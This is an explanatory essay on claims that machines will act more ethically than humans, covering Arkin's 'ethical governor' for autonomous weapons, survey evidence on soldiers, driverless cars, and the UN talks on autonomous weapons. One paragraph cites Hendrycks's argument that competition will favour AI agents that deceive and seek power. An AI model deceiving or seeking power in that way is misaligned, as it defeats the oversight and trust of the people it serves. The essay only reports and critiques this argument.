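# Claims that machines will be more ethical than humans, and what was delivered

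## What these claims say and how they can be checked

Since the 2000s, engineers, companies and governments have argued that machines will behave better than people in work where human failure can lead to deaths or loss of liberty. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed robots that would obey the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers do. Companies that run driverless cars, such as Waymo, compare their crash records with those of human drivers. Supporters of using algorithms in criminal courts hoped they would make bail and sentencing decisions fairer, and Facebook presented AI as the long-term solution to harmful posts.

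All of these began as promissory claims, which are statements people make about what a technology will do later in order to win money, permission or patience for it before the evidence exists. That purpose distinguishes them from ordinary forecasts. A promissory claim may still be sincere, and it may come true.

### The shared argument

Proponents usually argue that people do the job badly because of fear, fatigue, anger or prejudice, and that machines will do it better because they have none of these. They conclude that governments should not ban or delay the machines.

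In a common version of the claim, scholars expect driverless cars to make roads much safer because human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents (Dombrovszki, 2021, *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*). That figure describes human drivers and doesn't measure the errors that software would add.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, they observe that guns "have no ethical compass" and propose AI that would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. They write that such a system would have made the El Paso gunman's rifle useless in the Walmart car park. Their evidence is two computer simulations that use a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from logical formulas). In the first, the prover works from the principle that killing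 is wrong because it cuts a person off from every future goal. In less than a second on a laptop, it derives that the attacker must not fire and finds no exception, so the gun locks. In the second, the prover takes three seconds to establish that someone may shoot the attacker to save four police officers, so that person's gun stays unlocked.

The simulations are, as Bringsjord and colleagues write, "confessedly simple". The proofs begin from formulas that already state what each person knows, wants and intends. A lock on a real rifle would have to infer all of this from sensor data within moments. Yet Bringsjord and colleagues end the paper by asserting that ethically correct AI could "today" stop drunk driving.

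The paper also expresses hope for stricter gun laws, so it stops short of arguing against bans and delays. An American official made that argument about nanotechnology in 2004. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) quotes the Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology, who listed food for the hungry and sight for the blind among the possible benefits and concluded that "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress. Joly suspects that moral duty is replacing the older appeal to technological progress. The change matters to regulators because anyone who wants to wait must now answer for the people the technology might have saved, even though nobody has yet counted any such people.

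The weakest step in these claims is from "machines lack our failings" to "machines will do better". Machines may have failings of their own and may acquire some of ours. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive and seek power. He reasons that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and so will tend to win. His argument rests on evolutionary theory and invented scenarios rather than measurements, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence about how machines behave, as well as how people do.

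### Three meanings of "more ethical"

Calling a machine "more ethical" than a person can mean that it causes less harm, follows rules more reliably, or makes better judgments. Advocates often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

Whether a machine follows the rules and how much harm it causes are separate questions. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon might comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, in every attack, and more people might still die if governments that no longer risk their own soldiers go to war more often. Dombrovszki answers that this objection would count against any new weapon that gives one side an advantage. That may be right, but a compliance rate still does not measure casualties. The same problem arises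 with driverless cars. Human drivers often bend the rules, and Dombrovszki wonders whether a driverless car could decide that exceeding the speed limit by 10% is appropriate. The car's safety and its compliance with the traffic code would have to be checked separately, since neither would establish the other.

In a thought experiment that Dombrovszki discusses, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a man who follows rules without exercising moral judgement. He is a sociopath who joins the army of a country that is defending itself. He attacks only combatants and uses only proportionate force because he is good at following orders, but he never sees the suffering he causes as a reason to hold back. Purves and his colleagues think it would be wrong to send him to war, and wrong for the same reason to send an autonomous weapon. Dombrovszki accepts the comparison but does not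 consider it a defect in the weapon, because armies want machines that follow directions exactly and the duty to act from right intentions plausibly falls on commanders. On either view, an observer could not infer from the soldier's perfect record what he would do in a case the rules did not cover.

Better judgement is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examines Delphi, a language model that another team had trained to pass moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. Its training data drew heavily on the website Reddit, and a majority vote among three paid online workers settled which verdicts counted as correct. Talat and colleagues point out that such a model can at best reproduce the opinions of the people who supplied its labels. A perfect score would mean complete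 agreement with those people, so the test could not identify a machine that judged better than they did. Talat and colleagues also reject the average opinion as a standard of ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent, and averaging removes the dissent.

### Better than which human?

Claims about harm have the same difficulty. Every comparison needs a human baseline, which is the human performance used to judge the machine, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

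Imagine a town where sober drivers cover 95% of the miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk drivers cover the other 5% and crash eleven times per million. The average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.5 crashes per million miles.

If the average driver crashes 1.5 times per million miles and a sober driver crashes once, a driverless car that crashes 1.2 times has 20% fewer crashes than the average driver and 20% more than a sober one. Both comparisons are accurate, so a company could publish the first and its critics the second.

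A third possible baseline is a human with technical help. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that software could refuse to let a drunk person drive. If the town fitted such a device to every car, and it worked, the human rate would fall to 1.0 and the driverless car would lose its advantage. The average human is a fair baseline when the machine will replace drivers of every kind and there is no other alternative. If a government could instead make people better at the job, the machine should be compared with the assisted human. Similarly, a bail algorithm may outperform the average judge but do no better than a judge with more time or fuller information.

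### What a promise does before anyone can test it

Promises have effects long before anyone knows whether they are true. Scholars of science and technology study these effects under the name "sociology of expectations", as in the journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (1993), an early statement of the central idea, describes how promises turn into requirements. Once a laboratory has announced what a technology could do and a ministry has funded it, people must deliver what was at first only a possibility. Joly explains that a new technology needs support before it can earn a return, and that because projects compete for public money, their promoters have to make credible claims of improvement to get it.

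For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, the people who had shared that confidence found it hard to explain. One regulator recalled that the promise had also shaped the oversight body, which included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because the discussion had been about whole organs.

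Two of Brown and Michael's findings bear directly on regulation. First, entrepreneurs gain as soon as expectations raise the value of their shares, while investors, patients and policymakers usually bear the consequences of later failure, so little restrains entrepreneurs from exaggerating. Second, people close to the research tend to know its weak points, while people who merely use the results are more confident. Brown and Michael add that scientists themselves sound more confident when they are raising money. A regulator who hears only from company founders will hear claims made with that same confidence.

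Promoters of a technology are seldom held to account when their promises fail. They blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society, and Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, complains that their own credibility goes unexamined. The wording of a claim can also protect it from being proved wrong. Suppose an engineer says that a robot will spare civilians "if properly designed", and the robot then kills civilians. The engineer can reply that the design was not proper. If good results are the only sign of proper design, no result can count against the claim. To make it testable, the engineer would have to define proper design in advance without mentioning the outcome, by specifying the sensors, the test, the pass mark and the deadline.

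Broad promises are similarly protected. Joly observes that generic promises, such as those made for biotechnology as a whole, do not in principle face tests of validity, although repeated failures of more specific promises can damage them. The remedy is to break a promise into parts. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) distinguishes the claims that a technology will work, that people will adopt it as intended, and that it answers a real need. For the gun lock to succeed, all three would have to be true. Its inventors have some evidence that the logic runs, but almost none that manufacturers would fit the lock or that owners would leave it in place.

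A promise about a technology can come true partly because people believe it, since their money and use can make the technology good. A missed date therefore shows that the forecast was wrong, but doesn't prove that the person who made it acted in bad faith.

### Regulating early or late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma regulators face in choosing when to act on a technology. Early on, a government can still steer the technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". By then, industries and habits have grown up around the technology.

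A promissory claim affects the early stage, when regulators lack knowledge and the promoter offers them confidence instead. If they accept it and wait, they will have better evidence later but less power to act on it.

The dilemma is real, but it doesn't always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often catches up with the technology. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut car emissions later. Civil aviation became very safe because engineers built in layers of redundancy and competent organisations ran it. Control has worked less well where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. Machines that take over human judgement fit both descriptions fairly well. For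 instance, the harm a courtroom algorithm does depends on how judges use its output.

Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone easily. A permit for fifty driverless cars with compulsory crash reports meets that test better than a national exemption from safety rules. A ban can also meet it if legislators are able to lift it, but it may prevent people from gathering the evidence.

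### Are weapons and cars held to different standards?

Dombrovszki thinks that philosophers apply these cautions selectively. They treat driverless cars as a problem to solve and autonomous weapons as something to prohibit, although most of the objections apply to both. Hackers can attack either machine, and either can kill someone when no one is clearly to blame. Recognising a police officer's hand signals in city traffic may be no easier than telling a soldier from a civilian. On this view, to be consistent, people must welcome both technologies or reject both.

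Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had already replied that driverless cars are built to make traffic safer and would rarely face lethal choices, whereas an autonomous weapon exists to make such choices and would do so constantly. Dombrovszki counters that combatants are lawful targets, so only accidental civilian deaths belong in the comparison, and that a weapon in a just war also serves to protect people.

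The counter-argument assumes that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where civilians are unlikely to be, but wars are also fought in cities. Neither side says much about how easily outsiders can check the results. Police and insurers record car crashes on public roads, and anyone can count the miles. But armies keep their strike data secret, and their enemies use camouflage and deception to make targets hard to identify. Dombrovszki concedes that whether either machine will reduce harm is an empirical question. If so, a regulator may reasonably set stricter requirements for the technology whose results outsiders cannot see.

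### Four questions for each case

Weapons, cars, courts and content moderation differ too much for a single measure of success. The same four questions apply to all of them:

1. What did the promoter promise, against what human baseline, and by when?
2. What did the promoter ask regulators to do, or to refrain from doing?
3. Did the regulators cite the promise, and what else explains their decision?
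4. What did the technology deliver, and how did anyone measure it?

The third question is the hardest to answer. An official may cite a promise to justify a decision made for other reasons, such as industrial competition, limited legal powers or lobbying, and a promise may also sway officials who never mention it. A citation in a rule or a hearing is evidence of influence, and the evidence is stronger when the regulator had other options and gave the promise as the reason for rejecting them. The fourth question needs care because the company that made the promise often holds the data and chooses the measure.

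## Ronald Arkin's proposal for robots that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to produce a working design for robots that would behave better than human soldiers. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and he submitted his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, in September 2009. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) presented his argument to a wider audience. He wrote that no armed robot would be perfectly ethical, but he was convinced that robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing".

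Arkin argues that robots would follow international humanitarian law more reliably than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He compares the robots with ordinary soldiers under the stress of combat. He gave no date for when robots would reach this standard.

### Six reasons

Arkin offers six reasons for his view. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Future robots will carry better sensors than any soldier, including radar that works through walls. Engineers can leave out fear and anger. Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this was partly why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Computers can combine reports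 from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working beside soldiers could record and report violations, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

Several of these advantages do not require a machine that chooses its own targets. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger either, better sensors could inform a soldier's decision, and an unarmed robot with a camera could report war crimes. In the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) said he would welcome software that advises soldiers on ethical decisions.

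The case for autonomy itself rests mostly on speed and on freedom from emotion and from scenario fulfilment, the human tendency to fit new information to what one already expects. The USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 shows why these might matter. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's instruments had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. But software misidentifies aircraft too. In 2003 a Patriot air-defence battery, which Arkin lists among existing autonomous systems, classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its American crew fired and killed both airmen.

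### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from an army survey, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Between late August and early October 2006, a small team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq and held focus groups. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the team had surveyed troops' mental health before, but never their ethics. Commanders wanted to use the results to improve training.

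About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants. The survey's definition of mistreatment covered theft, needless damage to property, and needless hitting or kicking (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought that troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

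Published accounts of the survey differ somewhat. Arkin reports that 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. The figures in Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues' *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011) imply 56%. The paper also says that 13% of soldiers needlessly damaged property, which is hard to reconcile with 10% for all kinds of mistreatment combined.

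The findings are disturbing on either set of figures, but they are weak evidence for the comparison Arkin wants to make. The team had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, so the results probably overstate misconduct across the whole force. They also mostly measure theft, vandalism and assault by troops on the ground. Arkin's software controls whether a robot fires a weapon, and the findings don't show how often soldiers or pilots shoot at the wrong people. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer to measuring this. It found that all the men in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, but these figures count witnesses together with killers.

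Soldiers' conduct can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 found similar results, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his division. Unit leaders showed their soldiers clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who had answered the 2007 survey with 421 surveyed about three months after the training. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

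Warner and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may have learned only which answers their leaders wanted. But a fall of more than half after about an hour of discussion suggests that untrained soldiers are too easy a baseline for robots. Arkin thinks it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of combat, even with training. This result, published a year after his paper, is evidence that training can at least bring them closer to obeying those laws.

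In discussing human failings, Arkin also cites a claim from the Second World War that only 15% of American soldiers fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since disputed the figure. If it is right, it counts partly against his proposal, because a reluctance to kill also protects people, and engineers would have to replace that reluctance with explicit rules.

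### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's main answer to human failings is the "ethical governor", software that sits between a robot's ordinary controller and its weapons. He took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor either lets it through, changes it or blocks it. The process runs only after a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It has five steps:

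1. **Identify the target.** The robot's sensors classify an object, for instance as a combatant, and attach a level of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds fire. It may move to get a better view.
2. **Describe the situation.** The software turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
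3. **Check the prohibitions.** The governor compares these statements with coded rules from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force. A single match blocks the attack.
4. **Check the obligations.** At least one active rule must require an attack. If none does, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
5. **Weigh the expected harm.** The governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable damage to civilians and buildings. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

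The third and fourth steps form a short logical test. If F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, each true or false in the current situation, then the attack may proceed to the last step only if

not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ).

The robot therefore holds fire by default. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the designers had classified the cemetery as cultural property.

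The last step is less strict. People score the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table converts the score into a limit on the collateral damage the robot may cause: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The designers invented these limits for the prototype. The law contains no such table, but it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

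### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Another simulation shows how the steps work together. A drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flies a fixed route, with permission to attack enemy troops, tanks and small convoys inside the kill zones. It detects a convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack because the designers programmed it to do so for every identified enemy.

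None of the prohibitions applies to the proposed attack, and a rule that enemy convoys "must be engaged" creates the obligation to attack. The governor then tests release points for a bomb. It rejects one because the blast would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It also rejects any that would damage the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify the harm. It eventually permits the attack from a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

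That result depends on the designers' decision to give targets in the area a necessity score of 2. With a score of 1, the governor would have had to find an attack that harmed no civilians or hold fire.

The governor also tries weapons from most to least effective and stops at the first one that meets the limit, so it never checks whether a smaller weapon would spare the taxi. In the designers' sample figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could hurt civilians within 20 feet. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but that is a moral judgement, which the designers had made in advance.

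The simulation also gave the governor the facts that are hardest to establish in war, including the identity of the convoy and the locations of the protected buildings. The governor used invented blast figures. The designers call accurate identification amid the confusion of battle a "major assumption" of the research. Like the gun-lock simulations of Bringsjord and colleagues, the demonstration shows that software can apply rules to a correct description of the world.

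### After an attack, and before one

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe another component, an "ethical adaptor" that acts when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. The excess harm raises a variable they call guilt. As the variable passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. The robot doesn't have to feel anything for this to work, but someone or something has to report the damage accurately.

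In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan present a "responsibility advisor". Before the mission, it shows the operator the rules that will apply and requires a named person to accept responsibility. It also covers overrides, which let an operator switch individual rules on or off. Changing the permanent rules, which come from the laws of war, requires permission from two people.

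### The limits Arkin set

Arkin is more cautious than many people who use his argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called better-than-human compliance attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He expected it only under "bounded morality", in which a robot would have to behave properly in one narrow type of mission without needing a person's full moral abilities. His 2015 examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers and to be used in intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency.

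These limits make the proposal more plausible but weaken Arkin's evidence. The troops in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents, and he lists the lack of a clearly defined enemy among the causes of war crimes. If robots are to work only where the enemy is easier to recognise, they should be compared with soldiers in those places, who may also behave better there. Arkin offers no figures for those soldiers.

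Arkin also wants people to be able to override the robots while they operate. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that machines will react faster than people. If a robot attacks within a second, nobody can review the attack in time, and if it waits for a person's review, it loses much of its speed.

Arkin asked governments for a temporary moratorium rather than a permanent ban. He supported the 2013 call for a moratorium by Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, and argued that Human Rights Watch's demand for a ban was premature. He thought armies should not deploy the weapons until someone had shown that they protect civilians, but that researchers should be free to investigate whether they do. This position is more modest than the claim that any delay is unethical, because it puts the burden of proof on the developers.

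In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), an opinion article for the *Boston Globe*, Arkin wrote that governments should ban the weapons if the technology cannot reduce collateral damage. But he named no test, pass mark or deadline, so supporters could always ask for more research. In 2015 he had written that if AI researchers collectively declared the goal unattainable, he would take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. That doesn't follow, because AI could succeed at many other tasks and still fail to judge who is a lawful target.

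### Could a robot tell a fighter from a civilian?

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objects that the governor applies its rules too late, after the robot has already had to identify its target. In *Grounds for Discrimination* (2008) and later articles, he argued that sensors may detect a person but no software can reliably tell whether that person is a civilian. The law largely defines civilians as people who are not fighters, which gives programmers no description to copy. A civilian can also lose protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier has to infer this from what people are doing and why. Wounded and surrendering fighters are protected too. Sharkey also doubts that anyone can calculate whether civilian harm is excessive, which the governor's table attempts to do.

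Arkin accepts that telling fighters from civilians is unsolved and lists it among the "daunting problems remaining". He proposes choosing missions where it is easier and having the robot take risks to learn more before it fires. The setting matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. On a front line with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would mark 855 fighters and 5 civilians as targets. In a town with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would mark about 10 fighters and 50 civilians.

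The reply therefore works only in some places. A perimeter in a demilitarised zone resembles the front line in the example. Clearing rooms is a strange choice for the same list, because a family may be inside.

Sharkey's objection depends on the state of technology, so better AI could weaken it. Software now recognises objects and describes scenes far better than it did in 2008. But recognising a rifle is still easier than working out whether the person holding it is a fighter, a guard or a farmer. An enemy also has good reason to deceive the machine.

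The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. He says critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm, and he cites psychological research showing that real people under threat do none of this reliably. This evidence is a good reason not to judge machines against an ideal soldier, but his conclusion about the machines is still a forecast.

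*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* similarly forecasts, from a military point of view, that the weapons will make the use of force more ethical, given "responsible design", suitable controls and experienced operators. Like the phrase "if properly designed", those conditions make the forecast untestable unless they are defined in advance.

### Is obeying the law enough?

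In *Algorithmic Moral Control of War Robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned whether a weapon would deserve to be called ethical even if its governor applied the rules perfectly. The laws of war and the rules of engagement are not the same as morality, and the army that sends the robot also writes its mission rules, scores its targets and controls the overrides. A cruel or careless commander could set a high score for military necessity and get the governor to permit an attack that kills many civilians.

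Arkin could reply that he set out to make robots comply with the law, not to reproduce human morality, and that soldiers also fight under rules their commanders write. This defends the design but makes the claim for it more modest. The governor might guard against a soldier's rage or panic, but it offers little protection when commanders want the wrong thing. Arkin's own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes revenge, genocidal thinking and deliberate strategy, and commanders could pursue that strategy through the orders they give the robot.

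Ryan Tonkens, another philosopher, objects to the goal of building such robots. In *Should Autonomous Robots Be Pacifists?* (2013), he argues that people should not build machines to kill, even if the machines could obey the law and make war somewhat less inhumane. Arkin agrees that peace is always preferable but says his argument applies only once restraint has failed. Tonkens's conclusion depends on pacifism, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks some wars are just. Elke Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) makes a related challenge that does not depend on pacifism. She thinks people should ask whether their present choices are leading to a more violent future, instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law. Arkin's figures cannot settle that question because they cover conduct within a war and not how many wars there will be.

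Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, since its programmers and commanders may be unable to predict or control its choices. Arkin answers that robots are not moral agents and that a human must always bear responsibility, as with other weapons. The advisor records who that person is, but this doesn't make the weapon's actions predictable.

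Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offer a stronger answer in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compare armed robots with other engineered products, for which a society sets a tolerable failure rate and requires manufacturers to meet it. They argue that the main moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and that some could. Their argument depends on regulation, because somebody must set the tolerable rate and check that the weapons meet it. Military secrecy would make that check difficult.

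### From a simulated drone to a scoring system

Arkin's laboratory built a proof of concept and tested it in simulation. He described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was far from a system that an army could use. His 2015 and 2020 articles report no fielded version. They repeat his thesis about future robots and cite the same 2006 survey as evidence about soldiers. The AI that armies have used to help people select targets in Gaza and Iran was developed separately.

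The closest successor is ASIMOV, a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US military. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and refers to the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the programme, with recipients including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) that another recipient, CoVar, had a contract worth $8 million.

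Researchers in DARPA's ASIMOV programme are trying to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. They simulate many versions of a mission, varying the difficulty. The programme builds no weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

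*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Alan Wagner and two Lockheed Martin engineers, describes a scoring method that is still under development. The method starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Added letters record abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm or taking account of honour. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's design and test record, and its behaviour in simulation.

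The method separates legal compliance from wider ethics more clearly than the governor did, which partly answers Matthias's objection. Its worked example, the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, comes from Arkin's 2009 book. A high score would show that a weapon had exceeded the legal minimum in simulated missions, but not that it behaved better than soldiers, because the method does not put soldiers through the same missions.

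## The humanitarian argument in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Arkin's thesis that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers had been tested only in simulations when governments began to debate it. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. That same month, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which lets its forces develop such weapons subject to internal tests and reviews. The United States explained in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the policy aims to reduce unintended attacks and to let personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

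In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, asked every government to suspend work on the weapons until states had agreed on rules for them. He accepted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, but wrote that letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives overall. His moratorium would have given governments time to examine the promise that machines would be more ethical than humans. The directive left that examination to the department that wanted the weapons, and a ban on development would have stopped it altogether.

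### Talks that any member could block

In 2014 the argument moved to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal, but in 1995 they still agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had put them into general use.

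After three informal meetings, formal talks began in 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of delegations from member states. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from that year's session that most states already considered a legally binding instrument the best option. The United States, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" and suggested that autonomous functions could help armies apply it.

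### What the United States promised in 2018

Five months later, the United States expanded that suggestion into a six-page paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). American officials wrote that AI might reduce car accidents and improve surgery, so its potential to save lives in war also deserved attention. They cited technology magazines and websites for the civilian examples. They then listed five ways the technology could protect civilians, mixing equipment already in service with equipment they hoped to have.

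| Proposed benefit | Already in use in 2018 | Expected or under development |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions that destroy or disable themselves | Mines and anti-aircraft rounds | Heavy machine-gun bullets that break up after a set distance |
| Greater awareness of civilians | Nothing proven; work on AI analysis of surveillance video had begun | Software that helps commanders notice civilians, hospitals and cultural sites |
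| Better prediction of damage | Software that estimates collateral damage in minutes instead of hours or days | More accurate and more frequent estimates |
| Automated targeting | Guided missiles; submunitions that detect and attack tanks | A guided bomb of about 200 pounds; a missile with a 10-pound warhead |
| Less need to fire in self-defence | Scout robots, gunfire locators, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets | More distance from the enemy, giving troops time to wait before firing |

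The strongest evidence concerns precision. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War, before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. An accurate weapon can also carry less explosive, which reduces the danger to people nearby.

But people had chosen the bridge as a target, and aircrew pointed the laser that guided the bombs. The example shows that guidance helps a weapon hit what a person has selected, but not that a weapon can select targets well. The paper's closest examples to an autonomous weapon are the submunitions that search for armoured vehicles and the guns that shoot down rockets and shells. A tank or a rocket in flight is much easier to tell from a civilian than an enemy fighter is, and the paper gives no example of a weapon that can tell fighters from civilians.

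The paper also contains no count of civilian casualties. Greater precision may reduce the harm from each strike while total harm rises. Suppose guided bombs cut the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one, and commanders, confident that they can now spare bystanders, order 300 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 300. Armies may not behave like this, but a list of weapon features is not enough to tell whether they do.

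The American officials also made little use of Arkin's comparison between robots and frightened or angry soldiers. They mostly compared newer weapons with older ones. Only their section on self-defence deals with soldiers under pressure, and most of the equipment it lists helps by keeping troops out of danger or showing them where shots came from.

The United States concluded from these examples that governments should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. The conclusion is much broader than the evidence. The software for noticing civilians and predicting damage is decision support, meaning it informs a choice a person formally makes. A treaty could prohibit weapons that choose human targets without human control and still permit that software, along with guided missiles, self-destructing shells and rocket interceptors.

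The two sides disagreed partly because they used different definitions, and they could both have been right about the weapons they had in mind. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that its definition depends on whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, however simple its software is. Under that definition, an old anti-rocket gun can count as an autonomous weapon, and its good record can be used as evidence for the whole category. In an August 2018 report, Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that would operate without meaningful human control, and said that none existed yet.

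### From a working paper to an agreed principle

In 2019 all the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Principle (h) includes the humanitarian argument, but states only that "consideration should be given" to using emerging technologies in autonomous weapons to uphold compliance with humanitarian law.

American delegates soon gave the principle a stronger meaning. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States told the experts that it "recognizes" that the technologies can be used in this way, and described obtaining the benefits as one of the main humanitarian challenges before the group. On that view, a state that held the technology back would be failing to address a humanitarian problem.

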